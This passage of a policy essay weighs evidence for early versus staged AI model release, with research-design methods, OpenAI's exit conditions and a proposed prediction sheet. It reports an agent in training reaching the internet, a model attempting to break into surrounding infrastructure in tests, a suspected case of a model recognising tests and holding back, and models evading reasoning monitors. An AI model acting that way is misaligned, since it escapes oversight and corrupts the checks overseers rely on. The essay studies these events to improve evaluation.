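These scores measure how well a model exploits a flaw that someone has already found, so they don't refute Schneier's claim that Mythos Preview is no better than other models at finding flaws. On a different test, built from 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. A developer therefore made available to the public, with safeguards, a model that succeeded about three quarters as often as Mythos Preview on this test.

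We can't tell which policy was safer by comparing what happened after each release, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were available during the same months to many of the same companies, and attackers could learn from both. If a bank avoided a break-in that summer, the reason might be that a flaw found with Mythos Preview had been fixed, or that the bank's own staff had used GPT-5.5.

A better test will be possible once the public can use a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Researchers could use the first such model to attack copies of the partners' software from before the Glasswing repairs. If it exploited most of the flaws that the partners had since removed, attackers could probably have exploited them too if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The researchers could then count real break-ins during the year after that model's public release. The results would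 favour staged access if attackers broke into the partners' software much less often than into similar software whose makers had no early access, and if organisations outside the programme suffered no more than they would have under an early public release.

That last condition is the hardest to check, and if it failed, early public release would look better. A small hospital that never had access to Mythos Preview might have started preparing sooner if its staff could have tried it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months, so the hospital would not have long to catch up.

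### Following the steps of a single case

When there is no good comparison group, researchers can study one case closely using process tracing, which breaks a causal explanation into steps and checks whether each step left the evidence it should have. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two of the tests that researchers use.

A hoop test checks a condition that must hold if a claim is true. If a detective's theory is that the butler committed the murder, the butler must have been in the house that night. The theory is wrong if he was abroad, but finding that he was at home wouldn't prove it, because everyone else who was there would also remain a suspect.

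Passing a smoking-gun test, by contrast, strongly supports a claim, but failing it does not rule the claim out. If a witness finds the butler standing over the body with a smoking gun, the butler is very probably guilty, but he may still be guilty even if nobody saw him with a gun. In Bayesian terms, a hoop test looks for evidence that we would almost certainly find if the claim were true, and a smoking-gun test looks for evidence that we would hardly ever find if it were false.

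We can apply both tests to the claim that Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers because people had used ChatGPT. According to this claim, OpenAI released ChatGPT, users posted its answers, moderators noticed that many were wrong, and the site banned such answers.

The hoop test is whether the ban came after the release. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the site introduced the ban within a week of ChatGPT's launch, so the claim passes. A ban from October 2022 would have refuted the claim. But passing doesn't rule out other explanations. The moderators could have read about ChatGPT in the news, or tried it themselves and disliked the results.

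A smoking gun would be a record from that week in which the moderators blamed answers that users had already posted. Kreitmeir and Raschky give the site's reason as the low rate of correct answers. That isn't quite enough, because the moderators could have discovered it by asking ChatGPT a few questions. But in the site's announcement, the moderators also complained that users had posted thousands of these answers and overwhelmed the volunteers who check quality. They could hardly have written this if nobody had been using ChatGPT on the site, so the claim passes this test.

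This confirms that use led to a reform, but it gives less support to early release than it might seem to, because the ban responded to a problem that the release had caused. The moderators might have had the rule ready on the first day if OpenAI had given them access a month before the launch. The reform also dealt with only part of ChatGPT's effect on the site. Stack Overflow acted against bad answers within a week but kept losing contributors for months.

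Researchers could test claims about laws in the same way, using drafts, committee papers and dated letters. For example, a finished draft from before the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire would refute the claim that those calls prompted the American ruling on AI-generated voices. A letter in which an official asked for the ruling because of the calls would be nearly conclusive evidence for the claim.

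### What a better study would look like

The best evidence would come from a trial in which a lottery decided who got access first. Anthropic could have run one in June 2026, when it extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. It thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Since it can't admit them all at once, it could draw lots among those that meet its security requirements. They would all still get access eventually, and the random draw would make the organisations admitted early similar in size, budget and skill to those admitted later.

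Researchers would need to measure preparedness directly, for instance with harmless test attacks. They should run these before anyone gets access to a model, some months afterwards, and again when a much stronger model reaches the public. The last round matters most for the adaptation claim because that claim is about readiness for the next system.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose one bank in five falls for a test call that uses a cloned voice, and researchers want to know whether early access reduces this to one in ten. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), they would need about 200 banks with early access and 200 without. If they split Anthropic's 150 organisations evenly, each group would have 75, and they could reliably detect only a fall to about one in twenty or lower.

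The trial could also compare different kinds of release. Some banks could let all their staff use the new model, some could give it only to their security teams, and some could receive a written report on what it can do. If the banks where everyone used the model coped best with its successor, that would support broad early release. Staged access would be enough if the banks that limited the model to their security teams did just as well. If the report worked equally well, developers could help banks prepare without releasing the model to them.

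Banks talk to one another, so the groups would not stay fully separate. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing whole regions by lot for early access, instead of individual banks, though they would then need more banks. They could also test some banks just outside the early-access regions to see how far the lessons had spread.

Governments sometimes create a comparison by accident, as Italy did. According to Anthropic, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of the company's later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After an order like this, researchers could compare organisations that had relied on the models with those that had not. But they would need measurements of both groups' defences from before the order, and few people would have collected these unless they expected the order.

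Even a perfect trial that gave the model to some banks and not others could not show whether early release speeds up AI development. If the release brought the next model forward by a year, both groups would have a year less to prepare, so comparing them would not reveal the effect.

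## How should the argument be judged before the final outcome is known?

The trials that could best separate the effects of early release from those of other causes would take years, and developers will make release decisions about several more models before anyone has the results. Until then, we can judge how proponents and critics treat the evidence they already have. Imre Lakatos, Donald Campbell and Philip Tetlock developed ways to do this for scientists, public officials and forecasters, respectively.

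### Do the revisions lead to new predictions?

Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher of science, set out his method in a 1970 essay, *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He divided a research programme into a hard core of claims that its followers won't give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. He saw nothing wrong with changing these assumptions. He called a programme progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain failures afterwards. Newton's programme was progressive when Edmond Halley used it to predict that a comet seen in 1682 would return around the end of 1758, as it did.

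The hard core of iterative deployment is the idea that developers and society prepare best through contact with real systems. Decisions about how early to release, to whom, and how fast to develop belong to the protective belt, and OpenAI has changed its mind about each. In April 2026 Altman added resilience, which includes using models to secure open-source software and preparing defences that would work against any pathogen. He called this "an expansion of our long-held strategy of iterative deployment".

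The expansion is sensible, but it isn't progressive in Lakatos's sense, because Altman put more activities under the strategy's name without deriving a prediction from the change. He could have forecast, for example, that attackers would exploit fewer flaws in open-source projects that received AI help than in similar projects that did not.

OpenAI's revisions in August did better. They set a new target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up worrying activity. When an agent in training reached the internet in September, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI therefore met its target in a case it had not planned. However, this is a success for monitoring during training,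 and someone who opposed early public release could have set the same target and counted the same result as a success.

Lakatos did not think anyone could condemn a research programme immediately, because a degenerating programme can recover. He thought a scientist could reasonably stay with one if they admitted its poor record. That tolerance suits physics, where someone who persists with a bad theory mostly wastes their own time. It suits AI policy less well, because keeping a bad release policy puts other people at risk.

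### Is OpenAI committed to the policy or to the problem?

In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the American psychologist Campbell described "trapped" administrators, who have promised that a reform will work and so can't risk an honest evaluation. "Experimental" administrators instead stress how serious the problem is, and commit to trying something else if the first reform fails.

One of his examples was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. Road deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. But 1955 had been an unusually bad year. Officials tend to act after a bad year, and the next year tends to be closer to normal whatever they do.

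The same caution applies to OpenAI's incidents. The September escape did far less harm than the July attack on Hugging Face, but this doesn't show that the repairs made in between worked, because the incident after an exceptionally bad one will usually be milder even if the repairs did nothing. To know whether they worked, an observer would need the rate of such incidents over a long period, including the months before July.

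Altman has shown both of Campbell's attitudes. In the same April post, he called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out and promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". An experimental administrator would also name the alternative, for example by saying that OpenAI will switch to longer private testing if hospitals and banks are no better prepared by 2028.

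Since July, OpenAI has acted more experimentally than its language suggests. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says the company should not train or deploy a model unless it can make a credible safety case for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. By November, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process. They put the burden of proof on release, as Brundage wanted, but each one covers a single model, so OpenAI could write a sound safety case for every model it releases while society falls further behind.

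Critics can be trapped too, because someone whose reputation rests on predicting disaster finds it as hard to admit that a release went well as a governor does to admit that a crackdown failed.

### What people say when their forecasts fail

Tetlock, a political psychologist, collected forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades. For some questions, he first asked them how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it would be if a rival view was right. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports that experts whose forecasts failed changed their minds much less than their earlier answers implied they should.

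The forecasters defended themselves. They said that the conditions for the forecast had not been met, that an outside shock had intervened, or that the predicted event had almost happened. Some said it would still happen later, or that theirs was the better mistake to make. Others said that politics is unpredictable, or that something unlikely had occurred.

Several of these defences appear in the dispute over release:

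- OpenAI says its product safeguards would have prevented the July attack, which happened in a test with those safeguards off. This is the defence that the conditions were not met.
- Altman says the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced but led the company to its strategy. This is close to the right mistake.
- A supporter of the caution over GPT-2 could point out that the misuses OpenAI feared did come, only years later and with better systems. This is the defence about timing.
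- People who call the July attack a narrow escape from something much worse are saying that the disaster almost happened.

Any of these defences may be true, and Tetlock did not treat using one as proof of bad faith. But the experts showed bias by using them selectively. They often said they were almost right when their forecasts failed, but seldom said they were almost wrong when their forecasts succeeded. A fair proponent would therefore examine how many of the successful releases went well by luck as carefully as they explain a failure.

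thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, provides an example from the other side. OpenAI's newest models, released in November 2026, did slightly worse than their predecessor on some biological tests. He suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the tests and held back, whether or not by choice. If higher scores would have been alarming and lower scores are suspicious, no result can reassure him. He does have evidence for his suspicion, because OpenAI itself found more signs that this model knows when someone is testing it. But he should be willing to say which result would count against it. For example, the model's scores should rise if testers disguise the same questions as ordinary work.

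### Which exit conditions has OpenAI stated?

An exit condition is a circumstance, stated in advance, in which a proponent would drop or change the strategy. OpenAI has made at least five statements that could each serve as an exit condition.

| Statement | Measure | Threshold | Judge | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: the balance of benefits and harms from deployment could shift | None | None | None named | OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment |
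| 2023: the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase | A ratio, with no units | Any fall, by implication | None named | Nothing stated |
| 2025: risks may become unacceptable even relative to benefits | None | None | None named | OpenAI would look for safeguards, restrict access or release only the model's products |
| 2026: OpenAI may have to trade some empowerment for more resilience | None | None | None named | Users would get less freedom, and OpenAI would explain why |
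| 2025: a model reaches the Critical level of the Preparedness Framework | Tests of dangerous capabilities | A written definition for each type of danger | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its own safety group, with oversight by a board committee | OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards |

The first, third and fourth statements could be used to justify almost any decision. OpenAI could keep deploying models as before and say the balance has not shifted, or stop tomorrow and say it has.

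The ratio of safety to capability progress is more promising, because observers could define the units it lacks. In its September tests, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests disguised to get past its safeguards, while Sol refused 59%. This suggests that safety was improving, although capability also rose sharply. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra two months later suggests the opposite. According to thezvi, it was moderately better at cyber tasks, about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Because OpenAI did not fix a formula in 2023, we don't know whether the ratio rose or fell over the year, and each side can choose the comparison it prefers.

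The statement about the Critical level is the only one in the table with a measure, a definition and a named judge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the level for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on protected targets when given only a general goal.

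This specifies when OpenAI should become more careful, but not when it may proceed. To proceed, the company must judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It has not published a figure for what counts as sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the same criticism of the safeguards against misuse at the level below, High, saying it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

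An earlier version was stricter on this point. OpenAI (2023) scored each model again with its safeguards in place and allowed release only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower. It also promised that independent third parties would audit the scores. The 2025 version dropped the medium level and provides for outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. But it also made the Critical level for cybersecurity easier to reach. In 2023, a model could reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", and now doing so in many well-protected systems is enough. A model can still also reach it by carrying out novel attacks from only a general goal.

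The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These limits are reasonable, and outsiders would know from the announcement if OpenAI had used the exception.

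### Was the release of Astra an exit condition at work?

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It confirmed this on 1 September and began a limited rollout two days later. OpenAI did most of the safety work before the announcement. It had stopped some training for two weeks, moved Astra's training into better-isolated environments, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

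The evidence that Astra was dangerous was strong. OpenAI reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The evidence for the safeguards was more mixed. About one in twelve of the disguised requests got past the model's own refusals, though other filters might have caught some of them. In tests modelled on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its product safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

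That result would be very good news if Astra had not known it was being tested. thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as highly aware of when it is being evaluated, sometimes without mentioning it. But awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. RBC-Ukraine, reporting on a December 2026 OpenAI publication, says models that reasoned more about how they were being judged were more likely to obey warnings in real work than in similar tests. OpenAI conceded that passing a fixed set of tests does not guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

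The 2025 framework tells OpenAI's staff to set a threshold of effectiveness for every safeguard. In its September post, the company published the 91.5% figure but not the threshold it had required. The safeguard would have passed a 90% threshold but failed a 99% one, in which case other safeguards had to make up the difference. Comparing the result with a threshold is a test only if staff chose the threshold before seeing the result.

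OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It had apparently not done so when it announced that Astra had become Critical. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 update, and two weeks earlier OpenAI had described changes to the framework as future work. The company did specify new safeguards in August, as the framework required, but by then it already had a Critical model.

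We can judge an exit condition by whether OpenAI stated it beforehand, whether it applied, and whether the promised consequence followed. By that standard, the Critical level partly worked. It slowed development, although some smaller-scale work on Astra continued. It did not stop the release, but OpenAI had never said it would. The Critical level is better described as a checkpoint within iterative deployment than as an exit from it.

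The pauses in training are mostly a revision of the strategy. In August OpenAI said openly that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and by November it had decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. That rule was not in earlier versions of the strategy, and outsiders could catch OpenAI breaking it. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI giving something up, but OpenAI did so because it doubted that the model would stay within its authorised scope, not because of any of the five statements in the table.

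The calls to slow down are also a revision, though a less definite one. In June, before the attack, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed". It did not say who would decide when to slow down, or on what evidence.

A third possibility is that someone stretches the strategy's meaning by citing both the release of Astra and the withholding of its successor as successes for iterative deployment. OpenAI did not do this in its August or September post, neither of which mentions iterative deployment. The risk is greater in later retellings. A proponent who wants to count the autumn of 2026 as support should say what OpenAI could have done with these two models that would have counted against the strategy.

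The Critical level for cybersecurity can't serve the same purpose again, because a model could now become ten times better at hacking without reaching another threshold. thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both Critical and suggests that there should perhaps be a higher level. In November, OpenAI began offering GPT-6.2 Sol to ordinary paying users of ChatGPT's chat mode, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). OpenAI still limits the riskiest cyber uses to approved customers.

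OpenAI's models have not yet reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement in its framework. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released at the High level, meaning that the model helps about as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant. One sign of the Critical level is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. This is the most precise exit condition OpenAI has published, but it may come too late, because at four weeks per generation OpenAI could train three generations in the first twelve weeks, before it was sure that the condition applied. The framework's other sign, an AI research scientist better than any human, is meant to appear earlier but is harder to define.

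### Does commercial interest matter?

OpenAI earns money from releasing models, so its belief that release is safe is convenient, but that doesn't make the belief false. A drug company also profits if its drug works, and regulators require a trial rather than assume the drug is useless.

A company's financial interest matters most where the rules are vague. When it must decide whether safeguards are "sufficient", it will tend to resolve honest doubts in favour of its revenue, perhaps without noticing. Altman and Pachocki admitted that commercial and national competition create incentives that are "hard to escape". In *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, The Decoder found their support for slowing down somewhat awkward given the goals in the same post, which included an automated AI researcher and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth.

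By the same reasoning, decisions that cost OpenAI money deserve more weight. It gave up a planned release and used computing power for monitoring that it could have used for research. But CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the day after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it launched always-on agents called Dots and a less powerful model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Selling products that OpenAI considers safe is consistent with holding back one that it doesn't, but the launches make the sacrifice smaller than if it had nothing else to sell.

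An outside judge is more useful than guesses about motives. Six AI companies, including OpenAI, signed a White House accord in September that calls for an independent external auditor, but the accord is voluntary. OpenAI had already written in its 2023 essay that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems.

### Why irreversible harm can justify acting early

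Delaying a release can be justified even if the iterative deployment argument hasn't been refuted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a three-month delay would lose one unit of benefit, a permanent disaster would destroy 1,000 units, and the delay would halve the chance of the disaster. The delay is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 0.2%. Someone who thought the release had a 99% chance of going well and a 1% chance of causing the disaster should still wait, because halving the 1% risk would save five units on average.

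OpenAI accepts this way of thinking. One of its criteria for tracking a type of danger is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. It also wrote in the 2025 framework that new kinds of severe risk may call for significant safeguards even if the harm has never happened. Learning about such risks from experience would require waiting for the harm to occur.

This does not justify every delay. A three-month delay that would leave the risk unchanged is worth nothing, however bad the disaster would be. Delay can also cause permanent harm, for instance if attackers break into a hospital through a flaw that the withheld model would have found. Advocates of caution therefore need to say what the extra time is for. OpenAI's September pause meets this requirement because staff used the time to find and close gaps in the training environment.

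How reversible a release is also depends on its form. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats cyber misuse as a relatively low risk for models that stay on the company's own computers, because the company would probably notice small-scale misuse first and could withdraw the model. That is a good reason to accept more risk with these models than with ones anyone can download. It is less reassuring for a Critical model, because withdrawing the model does not take away working exploits that an attacker has already obtained from it.

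### A test sheet

Proponents could test the argument fairly by publishing a short list of predictions before the next major release. All the thresholds, dates and consequences below are proposals. The last row sets out a similar test for the case for caution.

| Prediction | Indicator | Proposed threshold | Date | Judge | If the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation: organisations become harder to attack | Success rate of one fixed 2026 open model against copies of typical company networks | Falls by at least a third | March 2027 to March 2028 | AISI | Defenders get stronger cyber models six months before the public |
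| Learning: a failure stays fixed | Share of disguised tests in which a new model attacks systems outside its task, with product safeguards off | Below 1% for each of the next three leading models | December 2027 | METR | OpenAI trains nothing larger until METR has checked the cause and the repair |
| Gradualness: public steps stay small | Rise in success on a fixed set of attacks, compared with the best earlier public model | At most 20 percentage points | Each release in 2027 and 2028 | AISI | The developer releases a weaker version first and waits six months |
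| Repairability: damage can be put right | Permanent harms to outsiders per million agent tasks | No rise across two generations, and no single event that kills 100 people | December 2028 | A public regulator | The developer withdraws public access to systems of that capability |
| Willingness to stop: OpenAI acts on warnings | Time from a highest-priority alert to a pause, unless staff show that the alert is false | 30 minutes in 95% of cases | Through 2027 | OpenAI's outside assessors | An automatic stop replaces the human decision |
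| Caution: extra time reveals faults | Serious faults that outsiders find during staged access and earlier tests missed | At least one in half of all staged releases | December 2028 | The same assessors | Developers shorten the period of staged access |

Some of these judges could already help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors of the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's procedures cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But the assessors work inside OpenAI at its invitation, so the sheet assigns the questions about society to AISI and a regulator. The regulator might start with OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), which explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law.

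Under the prediction in the adaptation row, if testers make 400 attempts in 2027 and 60% succeed, no more than 40% should succeed a year later. If 50% succeed in 2028, defenders have improved, but the prediction has failed. With 400 attempts each time, chance could account for about seven percentage points of the change, not enough to explain missing the target by ten. A proponent could fairly say that some progress is better than none, but would already have agreed that this much was too little.

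The learning row is informative only if METR runs enough tests of each model. A model with a true attack rate of 1% would get through 20 tests without an attack about 82% of the time, and through 300 tests about 5% of the time. METR would therefore need roughly 300 tests of each model, all without an attack, to be fairly confident that the rate was below 1%.

The September escape was in effect the first test of whether OpenAI acts on warnings, and the company may have missed its own 30-minute limit. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that OpenAI has since built a control that stops research models' output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Any future delay of more than about a minute will therefore come from the people deciding whether to give that instruction.
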